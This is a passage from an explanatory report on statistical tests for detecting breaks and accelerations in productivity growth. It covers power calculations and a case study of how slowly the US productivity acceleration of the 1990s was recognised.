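When the date is unknown, the analyst can run the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest F. This is often called the sup-F test:

sup F = the largest F(m), for every date m between 15% and 85% of the way through the sample

Testing many dates and keeping the largest F makes a high value more likely by chance, so the usual threshold is too low. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the distribution of the largest F when there is no break. For one parameter in a long series, the 5% threshold is 3.84 if the date is fixed in advance and 8.85 after a search. An F of 5 is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the date was fixed in advance.

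The date with the largest F is also the best estimate of when the change happened, but a search will produce such a date even when there was no break. Charles Jones searched US growth from 1880 to 1987 for a break between 1896 and 1970. The best date was 1933, when average growth appeared to rise by 1.6 percentage points. But the F statistic was only 2.1, far below even a lenient threshold of 6.2, because annual growth was so volatile.

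A search test assumes one sharp break. It can miss two breaks that offset each other, and it cannot show that a break was sharp. Zivot also applied it to an artificial series in which a parameter drifted a little every period. The test overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis of no break, with a statistic of 113, and gave a break date even though there was no single break. The test is most useful for a past change with many years of data on both sides.

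### Why the search leaves out the last 15%

When the date being tested is near the end of a series, the later average is based on only a few observations. Three strong quarters in a row can make it very different from the earlier average, and a search over every date is sure to find them. Andrews's thresholds require many observations on each side of every date tested, so he suggested leaving the first and last 15% of dates out of the search. With sixty years of quarterly data, that excludes the most recent nine years, which are usually the ones people are asking about.

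*Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (Van Norden, 2010) measured what happens when analysts search for a break closer to the end of a series. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) had tested productivity in US durable-goods manufacturing and left only 5% out of the search. Starting from that test, Van Norden fitted a constant-trend model to the same kind of monthly data, about 650 observations, and reshuffled the model's errors to make 10,000 artificial series with no break, so any rejection was a false alarm.

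| Left out at each end | False alarms in a 5% test | False alarms in a 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The false-alarm rate depends more on the number of months left out than on the percentage. It was about 9% when 5% of van Norden's long series, or 33 months, was left out, and about the same when the series was cut to ten years and 20%, or 24 months, was left out. An analyst therefore can't reliably test for more recent changes by dropping the early data and applying the 15% rule to what is left.

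A researcher can correct the threshold by simulation. Van Norden did this for Hansen's result, which remained significant at the 1% level. But a higher threshold makes real changes harder to detect.

### Several breaks

A search for a single break may well find nothing if growth slows and later recovers. Suppose growth is 3% a year for 25 years, 1.5% for the next 25 and 3% for another 25. The best single break explains only a quarter of the variation between these periods, because any break date leaves a mix of fast and slow years on at least one side.

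Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for this case in 1998. It gives each period its own average:

gₜ = μⱼ + uₜ, for dates t in period j

where μⱼ is average growth in period j and u is noise. Aptech's *Structural Breaks*, a page from a software company, gives a general version in which some parameters change at each break and others stay the same throughout.

For any given number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that leave the smallest sum of squared errors. To choose the number, the analyst can start with none and test whether adding one improves the fit by more than chance would. If it does, the analyst tests for a further break within each of the resulting periods, and stops when no addition passes. Each test needs a higher threshold than a test of a date fixed in advance, because searching over many dates makes it easier to find a good fit by chance.

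The method assumes that growth changes sharply and stays stable between changes, and that each period has a minimum length. It can therefore miss short booms and gradual changes. Like the search for a single break, it also has trouble near the end of the data. It suits a long history that may contain both slowdowns and recoveries. When Luca Benati applied it to productivity in several economies in 2007, he found surprisingly little evidence of breaks and turned to models in which the trend drifts.

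### A change near the end of the data

In 2003 Andrews published a different test for recent changes. It compares the last few quarters with every earlier stretch of the same length, instead of estimating a new growth rate from those few quarters.

If the null is simply a constant average, the analyst calculates how far growth in each of the last m quarters was from the average for the whole series. With ē for the mean of those m distances and σ̂² for the variance of growth around its average, the statistic is

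ψ = m × ē² / σ̂²

The analyst then calculates ψ for each run of m quarters before the suspected break, and compares the latest ψ with these values rather than with a theoretical threshold. With 200 earlier quarters and m = 8, there are 193 overlapping runs. If 6 of them have a larger ψ than the latest run, the p-value is about 3%.

This test is most accurate near the end of the series, where the search test is least accurate. In van Norden's simulations, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 5.1% two quarters from the end. The rate rose to 6.9% at sixteen quarters and 9.0% at thirty-two, where less history remained for comparison.

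The test assumes that volatility has not changed. If growth becomes more erratic, the latest quarters will look unusual even though the average is the same. If growth becomes calmer, a real change can look small next to the larger swings of the past. In Canada, the standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth fell from 3.6 to 1.7 points after the mid-1980s, so van Norden had to rescale the data before using the test. The test also assumes that the break date is known. When it is unknown, van Norden's version compares the largest value of the test statistic, ψ, over the recent past with the largest in earlier stretches.

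A low p-value means recent growth was unusual, not that the change will last. Most of the breaks van Norden found in Canadian data appeared in series ending in the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008, and several disappeared within a year as new or revised figures arrived. The test therefore suits an early check on a recent change, but the check needs repeating as more data come in.

### A trend that drifts

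If a technology spreads slowly, growth may change a little each year and never break. A state-space model separates the trend, which nobody can observe, from the growth that statisticians record:

recorded growth: gₜ = τₜ + noise

trend growth: τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + a small random change

Researchers usually estimate the model with a Kalman filter. Each year, the filter compares recorded growth with the previous estimate of the trend and moves the estimate toward recorded growth by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is large if the trend typically moves a lot and the noise is small, and tiny if the trend moves little and the noise is large.

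Callum Jones and colleagues used this method for both of their nulls. In their exponential model of US TFP, the trend typically moves by 0.1 of a point a year, while the noise is 3.2 points. With those values, the estimated trend moves by about 3% of the gap between growth and trend, so a year of growth two points above trend raises it by only 0.06 of a point. The 0.1 figure is very uncertain, and a larger one would make the filter respond faster. After a sudden, lasting change in growth, the estimated trend moves slowly towards the new rate, so the change looks gradual on a chart of the trend.

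Because the model assumes that the trend drifts, a drifting trend on its chart is not evidence of drift. In 1989 Jukka Nyblom devised a test of whether the random changes in the trend are zero. In the simple case, the analyst keeps a running total of each year's growth minus the average, squares the total at each year and adds the squares. The analyst then divides this sum by the number of years times the sum of the squared differences from the average. If growth was low early on and high later, the running total falls far below zero before it returns, and the statistic is large. The ten years in the Chow example give 0.36, below the 5% threshold of 0.47 that Zivot lists for long series, so this test does not reject constant growth either.

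Nyblom's test responds to both sudden breaks and drift, but doesn't indicate which occurred or when. Perron and Yamamoto (2012), in *On the Usefulness or Lack Thereof of Optimality Criteria for Structural Change*, found that a related test for general instability detects very small breaks more often than the search for a single date does.

Drifting-trend models are useful for estimating current trend growth and its uncertainty, which is often large. Benati's 90% interval for US trend growth at the end of the data was 1.6 percentage points wide. Van Norden points out that a constant growth rate would fit inside the US intervals at every date, and that Benati did not formally test for a change.

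### Switching between fast and slow growth

A regime-switching model assumes that growth has two possible averages and moves between them at unknown dates:

gₜ = μ(high) or μ(low) + noise

The model also has a fixed probability of leaving each regime. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) estimates that US TFP growth averages 2.0% in the high-growth regime and 0.6% in the low-growth one, and that each regime lasts about 60 quarters.

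The analyst uses the data to update the probability of each regime every quarter. If the probability of the high regime is 10%, allowing for a one-in-sixty chance of a switch raises it to 11%. Growth then comes in at an annual rate of 4%. This example assumes that the noise is typically 3 points, which makes such a figure about 1.5 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises the probability to 16%. Four such quarters in a row raise it only to 44%.

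Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, tried to get more out of the same years by adding other series. In standard growth theory, labour compensation per hour and consumption per hour worked grow at the same rate as productivity in the long run. A temporary jump in productivity should not raise all three for good, so their shared movement carries information about the trend. Kahn and Rich also included hours worked, with its own trend removed, to track the business cycle. For each of the four series, they wrote

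growth = its own average + γ × trend growth + λ × change in the cycle + its own noise

The trend affects productivity, compensation and consumption equally, so γ is the same for all three. It is zero for hours, and each series has its own λ. The trend switches between two regimes whose annual growth rates differ by about 1.5 percentage points, and the cycle has a separate switch for recessions. Kahn and Rich left out capital per hour because theory predicts that its level jumps when the growth regime changes.

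Adding compensation and consumption to productivity and hours raised the probability of high growth at the end of the data, in 2002, from about 50% to 97%. Adding either series alone also had a large effect. Over the whole period, adding compensation brought the model closer to the four-series result, but in the most recent years consumption gave the stronger sign of high growth.

The larger model also gave more false alarms. Kahn and Rich distinguish a real-time probability, which uses data only up to the date in question, from a retrospective one, which uses the whole series. Even their real-time figures used revised data and parameters estimated from the full period. The real-time probability of high growth reached 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992, but the retrospective probabilities for those dates were 10%, 8% and 5%. Kahn and Rich compared the two models' forecasts to check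 that the larger one was not just fitting noise. Its typical error one quarter ahead was 2.97 points, against 3.02 for the smaller model, and one year ahead the two were almost equal, so the comparison gives only weak support for the larger model's much more confident answer.

Van Norden raises two further objections to a later version of the model. It has only two regimes, so it must treat any improvement as a return to the fast growth of the 1960s. Its stated probabilities also ignore uncertainty about the model's parameters. In September 2006, the New York Fed's updates put the probability that the economy had been in the low-growth regime early that year at well under 10%. The estimate for that same period had risen to over 95% by December 2008 and fallen to under 60% fifteen months later.

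Having only two regimes is an especially serious limitation when looking for unprecedented growth. If productivity growth rose to 6% and kept climbing, the probability of the high regime would reach 100% and stay there, so the method cannot test for acceleration. It works best for deciding whether the economy has returned to an earlier rate of growth, when data on wages and consumption are available as a cross-check.

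### Testing for continuing acceleration

None of the break tests can establish that growth is still accelerating, because they reject constant growth whether the growth rate has risen once or every year. The two patterns are also hard to tell apart by fit. If the growth rate rises steadily over a period, a single step in the middle explains three quarters of the variation in the trend, and a steady rise explains the same share if the rate instead rose in one step at the midpoint. Only the remaining quarter of the variation can distinguish them, and noise obscures it.

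The direct approach is to regress growth on time:

gₜ = α + β·t + εₜ

If β is positive, the fitted growth rate rises by β percentage points every year. Charles Jones estimated this rise for the United States from 1880 to 1987 at 0.013 points a decade, which is close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.28. At the upper end, trend growth would have risen by three points over the whole period. The data are consistent with constant growth, but they can't exclude a substantial acceleration.

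A positive β is not enough either, since a single step also produces one. A one-point rise halfway through forty years gives a fitted slope of almost 0.4 points a decade. The analyst has to allow for the step and then see whether growth went on rising:

gₜ = α + δ·Dₜ + β·(t − m)·Dₜ + εₜ

D is 0 up to date m and 1 afterwards. The step at m is δ, and β is now the slope after m. A positive δ with β near zero suggests a growth-rate shift. A positive β is evidence of acceleration after m, and a negative β means that the initial gain is fading, as it would after a level effect. If m was chosen by a search, the threshold for β should come from a simulation that repeats the search.

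Japan shows why the slope matters, because a break test alone would have detected the increase in its average growth but missed the slowdown that followed. Charles Jones found that average growth was 4 percentage points higher in 1950–87 than in 1900–29, a highly significant increase. Within the post-war years, however, growth fell by about 1.8 percentage points a decade. Jones attributes this to recovery from the war, when new capital was scarce and very productive.

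Another approach uses the equation for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate equals aY^b. Taking logarithms gives

ln g = ln a + b × ln Y

so the analyst can regress the logarithm of the growth rate on the logarithm of output. Annual growth is sometimes negative and has no logarithm, so this requires averages over a decade or more. The advantage is that b covers both of the nulls as well as acceleration. As before, b is 0 for constant percentage growth and above 0 for hyperbolic growth, and it is −1 if output rises by a constant amount each year. The near-constant growth of US GDP per head implies a b close to 0, and the additive account of post-war TFP implies one close to −1.

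## How long a change in growth takes to detect

A test can easily miss a real change in growth, especially in the first few years after it happens. Statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real change, is higher when the change is larger, more years have passed and growth is less volatile. These three quantities are enough to estimate roughly how long detection will take.

### A lasting shift

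Suppose average growth is known and rises permanently by d percentage points in a known year. Each year's growth varies randomly around its average, independently of other years, with a standard deviation of s points. Average growth over the n years since the change then has a standard error of s/√n.

An analyst who is looking only for a rise, and who accepts a 5% false alarm rate, reports one when average growth is more than 1.645 standard errors above the old rate. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true rise must be larger by another 0.84 of a standard error. So d has to be at least 2.49 standard errors, which gives

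n = (2.49·s/d)²

For US productivity, s is about 2 points. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) puts the standard deviation of annualized quarterly growth at nearly 4 points, and averaging four independent quarters halves that. The last column of the table shows an economy with less variable growth.

| Lasting rise in growth | Years to detect, s = 2 | Years to detect, s = 1 |
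|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99 | 25 |
| 1 point | 25 | 6 |
| 2 points | 6 | 1.6 |
| 3 points | 2.8 | 0.7 |

These calculations are illustrative and rest on favourable assumptions. A shift half as large takes four times as long to detect, so important changes can go undetected for decades. Twenty-five years after a one-point rise in annual growth, the economy is more than a quarter larger than it would have been. A three-point rise would be detectable much sooner, so noisy data could explain a failure to detect it only for a short time.

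The rise in growth from a level effect may end before anyone can detect it. If a technology adds one percentage point to growth for ten years, the same test has a 47% chance of finding the rise at the end of the decade. If growth then returns to normal and the analyst averages over all twenty years, the chance falls to 30%, because the later years lower the average. In Wynne and Derr's "more reasonable" scenario for AI, which adds 0.3 points for a decade, the chance after ten years is 12%. The test would report a rise 5% of the time even if AI had no effect.

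### Growth that rises a little every year

Now suppose growth rises by r points every year, so that after t years it is r·t points above the old rate. Later years are more informative because the difference is larger, and the best test gives them more weight. The true rise, measured in standard errors, is then

(r/s) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

The sum of squares is roughly n³/3. Setting the whole expression equal to 2.49, as before, gives

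n = (3·(2.49·s/r)²)^(1/3)

If r is 0.1 and s is 2, detection takes nearly 20 years, by which time growth has risen by about 2 points.

To show that growth is still rising, and did not just step up once, the analyst has to estimate the slope separately from the initial step. This changes the 3 in the formula to 12, so detection takes about 60% longer.

| Rise in the growth rate each year | Years to detect faster growth | Growth by then | Years to detect a continuing rise |
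|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 31 | 1.5 points higher | 49 |
| 0.1 points | 20 | 2.0 points higher | 31 |
| 0.2 points | 12 | 2.5 points higher | 20 |
| 0.5 points | 7 | 3.3 points higher | 11 |

The hyperbolic economy described earlier, which starts at 3% growth, takes about 24 years to distinguish from constant growth in this way, and by then it is growing at 5%. The 24 years is a best case, because it assumes a test designed for exactly this path.

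### Simulations with Canadian data

Simulations by van Norden provide a check on the formula. They measure how quickly the end-of-sample test, which compares the latest quarters with earlier periods of the same length, would detect a change in the growth of Canadian output per worker. Van Norden scaled down the fluctuations in the actual data from before the late 1980s to match the less volatile years that followed, then drew at random from the full set to create 5,000 artificial histories for each case. Average growth was set at 1.4% a year until a chosen date and higher afterwards. The test always used the correct date for the change.

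The time needed for an even chance of detection was much shorter than the US figures above suggest. One reason is that Canadian growth was less volatile. Its quarterly standard deviation was 1.7 points at an annual rate, or 0.85 points a year if quarters are independent. The other is that for an even chance, the true rise only has to equal the test's threshold, so the extra 0.84 standard errors needed for an 80% chance drop out. The threshold is a little higher, at 1.96 standard errors, because this test also detects falls in growth. The formula becomes (1.96 × 0.85/d)², which gives results close to those of the simulations.

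| Growth rises from 1.4% to | Simulated wait for an even chance | Wait from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | About 5 years | 5.7 years |
| 2.8% | About 6 quarters | 5.7 quarters |
| 4.2% | Under a year | 1.4 quarters |

The close match is partly luck, because the formula treats the old growth rate as known, while the test has to estimate it. In another passage, Van Norden gives a slightly lower chance of detecting the smallest rise, roughly 40% after five years. The chance of detecting a doubling after five years is about 90%.

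A 50% chance of detection is low for a test that people will use to decide whether growth has changed. By the formula, an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1.4% to 2.1% takes almost 12 years. With noise of 2 points, as in the US, even a 50% chance would take 31 years.

### What lengthens the wait

The rule of thumb assumes that the analyst knows the old growth rate exactly. In practice it is an average over m earlier years, with an error of its own. If N is the wait from the rule of thumb, the true wait n satisfies

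1/n + 1/m = 1/N

With 50 years of earlier data and s at 2, a one-point shift takes 49 years to detect instead of 25. If N is larger than m, the equation has no solution, which means that no amount of waiting gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. This is true of a half-point shift with 80 years of earlier data, about as much as the quarterly US productivity series contains. Older data helps only if average growth was the same then.

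Business cycles also break the assumption that each year's growth is independent of the last. If a fraction ρ of one year's deviation from average growth carries over into the next, the wait is longer by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.5, so the 25 years become 37. Kahn and Rich note that productivity growth typically falls in a recession and rises sharply when the recovery begins, so an average that starts at the bottom of a recession counts the rebound as part of the new trend.

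If the date of the change is unknown, detection takes longer because Andrews's search test has a higher threshold, equivalent to 2.97 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting the change with 80% power then takes up to 85% longer.

If the trend drifts, each further year of data adds less information about the trend in 2026, because growth in 2040, for example, is only loosely related to it. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) estimates how fast the uncertainty about US trend growth in a given year shrinks as later figures arrive. Its model treats growth as a drifting trend plus a business cycle, and allows for revisions to the data. After twelve more years of data, 26% of the initial error variance remained for output per hour and 36% for TFP, so the margins of error were still about half and three fifths as wide as at the start. The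 estimates also lagged behind turning points in the trend, most visibly around 2001. With the full history, however, the intervals were narrow enough to show that trend growth had changed over the post-war period.

### What shortens it

Several series that share the same shift can shorten the wait, because their separate fluctuations partly cancel out. With k series of equal volatility and independent noise, the wait falls to 1/k of its former length. Three such series would cut 25 years to about 8. But recessions hit most series at once. If the correlation between their fluctuations is c, the wait is multiplied by

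(1 + (k − 1)·c)/k

If c is 0.5, using three series shortens the wait only to about 17 years, and no number of series can shorten it to less than half the original. Countries and industries that share customers, suppliers and interest rates therefore shorten the wait much less than the same number of independent series would.

Kahn and Rich find that their regime-switching model, which combines productivity with wages and consumption, would have detected the US shift of the 1990s within two years. The model estimates that shift at 1.6 percentage points, from 1.3% to 2.9%. By the rule of thumb, a shift of that size would take almost ten years to detect, and more than three years even with three fully independent series.

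The rest of the speed comes from two limitations of the model. It allows only two growth rates, so it needs less evidence to choose between them, and it has no fixed false alarm rate. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reports that the model also detected the 2005 slowdown within about two years. The paper lists several false positives, mostly around turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession, and warns that the model will always recognise a change late.

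A panel can also help when only some of its series change. In *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009) simulated many series at a time and raised an alarm when the accumulated forecast errors of any one of them became too large. When at least a fifth of the series broke at about the same time, this method detected a break more often in most of their experiments than monitoring a single series that was certain to break. In one case with 20 series, using the panel raised the chance of detection from 40% to 100%. When very few series broke, monitoring the single series worked better.

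A panel can raise an alarm even when total growth hasn't changed. Groen and colleagues point out that breaks in different components can offset each other, and their method does not measure the size of a break. When they applied it to 77 components of British retail prices, it signalled a break that the test on total inflation had missed, but a follow-up analysis of the total found only weak evidence of a change. An alarm from a panel of industries is therefore a reason to check which industries changed and whether they are large enough to affect total growth.

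### Testing every quarter

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test, so rerunning the test each quarter, when new productivity figures come out, raises the overall chance of a false alarm. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives the rates for an uncorrected 5% test repeated at equal intervals on a growing set of data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives the rate for ten tests.

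| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | Nearly 20% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Detecting a one-point shift in the US example takes 25 years, or 100 quarters. An analyst who tests every quarter over that period has a 37% chance of announcing a change that never happened. The chance would be 99% if the 100 tests were independent, but each test reuses most of the data from the one before, which lowers it to 37%.

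The chance of detecting a break that does not exist rises as testing continues. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) shows that an ordinary test, rerun whenever new data arrive, will with probability one eventually indicate a false break. Analysts also raise this chance by testing many series and many possible break dates. Van Norden ran hundreds of tests for each chart of Canadian productivity and notes that some were bound to be significant at the 5% level.

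An analyst who tests repeatedly can limit false alarms by using a stricter threshold for each test. In McPherson's example, testing at 1.07% each time keeps the overall false alarm rate for ten tests at 5%. If the analyst plans only two tests, one halfway through and one at the end, a common correction sets the threshold at 2.9% for each. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a study with this design and 90% power needs up to 10% more data than one with a single test, but if the effect is real it needs 22% less on average, because it can often stop halfway. With more flexible corrections, the analyst can choose the number and timing of the tests later, as long as the results so far do not influence the choice, as they would if the analyst tested only after a strong quarter.

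Monitoring without an end date needs a different method. Chu and colleagues devised procedures that limit the overall false alarm rate however long the monitoring continues. One of them adds up the forecast errors and raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary that widens with time. However, these procedures have low power. Groen and colleagues say that such tests on a single series have rarely succeeded in finding breaks because they have to be so conservative.

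### No evidence of change and evidence of no change

When a test does not reject constant growth, growth may have stayed the same, or there may be too little data to show that it rose. A confidence interval distinguishes these cases by giving the range of growth rates compatible with the data.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in US output per hour, outside farming and government, at 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. Growth was 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. With annual noise of 2 percentage points, an average over six and three quarter years has a standard error of 0.77 points, so the 95% interval for trend growth since 2019 is about 0.8% to 3.8%.

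That interval includes 1.5%, so these figures alone are not good evidence that growth has risen. It also includes 3.5%, which would be a very large rise of two points. If we also allow for the uncertainty in the earlier average, the change between the two periods lies between a fall of 1.1 points and a rise of 2.7, so the data exclude a lasting rise of three points.

The baseline matters as much as the interval. Growth since 2019 is 0.8 points above the previous cycle but only 0.1 points above the 2.2% average since 1947. The interval also leaves out two sources of error. Productivity swung unusually widely during the pandemic, so 2 points may understate the noise. The figures are also revised, as when the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%.

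To show that growth has not changed, an analyst has to choose the smallest rise that would matter and test whether the data exclude it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. If growth really is unchanged, the rule of thumb also gives the wait for this test, so an 80% chance of excluding a one-point rise requires 25 years of US data. The next table shows the strongest conclusion possible from a run of years when growth averages exactly the known old rate, again with noise of 2 points.

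| Years of unchanged average growth | Smallest lasting rise the data exclude (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.0 points |
| 25 | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 0.5 points |

Five years of ordinary growth are strong evidence that a technology has not already raised annual growth by three percentage points, but almost no evidence against an increase of half a point.

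## How late the US acceleration of the 1990s was recognised

US output per hour outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year over the following decade, according to Kahn and Rich. Economists now date the acceleration to around 1995, but most did not accept it until 2000 or later. This is the best-documented case of people trying to detect a change in growth as it happened, because several institutions published yearly estimates of long-run growth and archives have kept the figures they used.

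### What economists concluded at the time

An early claim of acceleration in the 1990s did not hold up. By mid-1995, official figures showed productivity growing by 1.7% a year since the end of 1990, up from 1.0% in the 1980s. Supporters of a new trend credited computers, business investment and corporate downsizing. *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?* (Filardo, 1995) tested the claim. A standard break test gave a p-value of 0.2%. But productivity usually rebounds after a recession, and the United States had one in 1990–91. Filardo therefore simulated 25,000 histories that included the recession but no change in trend. Judged against these simulations, the p-value was 1.2%, and it had been above 5% until the last three quarters of data arrived.

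The official figures also valued output at 1987 prices, which gave computers too much weight as they became cheaper. When Filardo repeated the tests with chain-weighted data, the break disappeared. The p-values rose to 98% and 79%, and growth looked steady at about 1.1% a year since 1973. Filardo was right to reject the claim of a break, but the data ended in the second quarter of 1995, so the tests could not have found an acceleration that was just beginning.

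*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) reports that in 1997 the economist Alan Blinder still put trend growth at 1.1%, the average of the previous 23 years. Van Norden quotes Robert Gordon, a specialist in US productivity, referring in 1998 to "the failure of measured productivity growth to accelerate significantly in the 1990s". In 1999 Kevin Stiroh, using data up to the third quarter of 1998, thought it was too early to tell whether 25 years of slow growth had ended.

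Edge and colleagues collected the long-run estimates published early each year by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and a panel of professional forecasters. The last column of the table shows productivity growth in 1996, according to the official figures available at each date.

| Early in | CBO | CEA | Professional forecasters | Growth in 1996, as then published |
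|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | – |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

Forecasters had good reason to be slow to recognise the acceleration. In early 1997, official figures put productivity growth at 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996, both below the average of the previous twenty years. The Congressional Budget Office raised its estimate somewhat in 1998 and 1999, while the Council of Economic Advisers hardly changed its own until 2000.

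In 2000 Gordon accepted that productivity growth had revived, but thought the improvement was largely confined to computer manufacturing and partly due to the business cycle. The 2001 recession helped settle the matter, because a cyclical gain should have disappeared in the downturn, but productivity growth stayed fairly strong. Kahn and Rich say that economists generally accepted only then that faster growth would last. Gordon dropped the cyclical explanation in 2003, after two more years of rapid growth. By then, Gordon's estimate of trend growth had risen from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.5%.

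Economists had been just as slow to recognise the fall in growth in the 1970s. The CEA estimated trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Economists now date that slowdown to about 1973, so the CEA took roughly six years to recognise its full size.

### What formal tests found later

Most of these judgements rested on comparing averages or smoothing the data by eye or by formula. Hansen's search of monthly data for durable-goods manufacturing, ending in early 2001, found a break in the mid-1990s with a p-value of 0.16%, which van Norden's correction raised to 0.97%. That is still strong evidence of a break, but the sector includes computer makers, so the result did not show that the whole economy had sped up.

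Tests on broader series gave mixed results. Edge and colleagues searched for a single break in data up to 2003 and got a p-value of about 10% for output per hour outside farming, but about 1% when they included farms. A single break is particularly hard to detect in this history because growth fell in the 1970s and then recovered. Van Norden cites two other sceptical findings from 2004. Ray Fair argued that late 1995 was simply a low point in the business cycle and that growth adjusted for the cycle improved very little over 1995–99. Tristan-Pierre Maury and Bertrand Pluyaud found weak evidence of a break in hourly productivity in 1995, and no evidence of one in GDP per head after the early 1980s.

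The evidence was still inconclusive in 2008. Turner and Boulhol (2008), in *Recent Trends and Structural Breaks in US and EU15 Labour Productivity Growth*, used data for 1970–2007 and forecasts up to 2009. They found a significant US break in the late 1990s only if growth in the forecast years was at the top of its 95% range. Growth had clearly risen, but not by enough relative to its past variation to be statistically significant. This roughly matches the power calculations for US data, in which a one-point rise takes about 25 years to detect reliably.

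Turner and Boulhol did find a significant break, in the mid-1990s, in the gap between US growth and that of the 15 countries then in the European Union. Subtracting one series from the other removes some of the fluctuations they share, which makes a change easier to see. But a change in either economy can cause a break in the gap. Europe had been catching up with the United States for decades and stopped in the mid-1990s, and Turner and Boulhol attribute the break partly to that. The break is therefore good evidence that the two economies diverged, but weaker evidence that the United States accelerated.

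### How fast was the Kahn and Rich model?

In a 2003 draft, Kahn and Rich wrote that their regime-switching model would have detected the change within one quarter, but this result relied on revised data. For their 2006 article, they reran the model on the vintages of data available each August from 1993 onwards. They then claimed only that the model would have given a preliminary sign within a year and a conclusive one within two.

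The model recognised the acceleration within two years of 1997, its estimated date for the switch to high growth. That is still fast, but if the acceleration began in 1995, recognition took three to four years. The probability of high growth rose clearly with the August 1998 data, and by August 1999 it was almost the same as the later, retrospective estimate. The model would still have been about six months ahead of the large upward move in professional forecasts.

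The exercise also drew on knowledge that no one had in 1998. Kahn and Rich used only the data available at each date, but they chose the model and its variables after the acceleration had become well known. The model's performance after publication is a fairer test.

In mid-2005 Kahn and Rich's model began to signal a possible return to slow growth, because wage growth was sluggish. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised wage growth upwards, and in November 2006 the model put the probability of low growth below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the episode a brief "false alarm", but later work at the Cleveland Fed with the same kind of model dates a slowdown to 2005, so the original warning now looks correct. The model's estimate for early 2006 also kept changing, from almost certainly high growth to almost certainly low growth and then to little better than even odds.

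Kahn and Rich also tried adding share prices, which can respond to news long before output does. These prices were so volatile that adding them made the model's assessments less stable, even in hindsight.

### Why the estimates kept moving

An estimate of trend growth can change because new figures arrive late, because statisticians revise old ones, or because later growth affects how economists interpret earlier growth.

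Publication lags matter most for total factor productivity (TFP). Goto and colleagues note that the Bureau of Labor Statistics released no TFP estimates in 1997 or 2005. Anyone estimating the current TFP trend therefore has to forecast at least one year of data, and sometimes several. Labour productivity figures come out every quarter with a much shorter delay.

Revisions to productivity growth figures are large. Goto and colleagues compared 32 vintages of US TFP, published from 1995 to 2022, with 408 vintages of output per hour going back to 1968. The first figure for a year's labour productivity growth typically differs from the latest one by about one percentage point. Revisions made more than five years after the first release are still typically about two thirds of a point. Many of these are benchmark revisions, in which statisticians change definitions or methods and recalculate decades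 of data. The first benchmark revision of TFP growth for 1998 did not come until 2004.

The revision of late 1999 greatly influenced views of the 1990s. Among other changes, statisticians began to count businesses' software spending as investment, as The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* describes. But estimated productivity growth for 1996 had already risen from 0.7% to 2.5% by January 1999, and the revision raised it only to 2.7%.

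The same revision also raised growth in the years before the acceleration. Averages calculated from the vintages in Edge and colleagues' paper show the effect:

| Figures as published in | Average growth, 1990–94 | Average growth, 1995–98 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.7 points |
| January 2000 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.4 points |

The revision raised the economy's apparent trend growth rate but made the change in trend look smaller. Analysts were therefore right to raise their estimates of how fast the economy could grow in 2000, although the revised history was slightly weaker evidence of an acceleration, apart from the extra year of strong growth in 1999. When asked about the revision that autumn, the professional forecasters said it had raised their estimates of long-run growth by only about 0.2 percentage points on average.

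To measure how much of the delay came from poor data, Edge and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a simple rule that each year moves the estimated trend 11.5% of the way towards recorded growth. They first applied it to the data available in each year, and the resulting estimates closely followed professional forecasts, including the dip in 1997 and the jump in 2000. They then applied it to the revised data of 2004, as if those figures had been available all along.

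| January of | Rule with data of the time | Rule with data of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 1997 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2002 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
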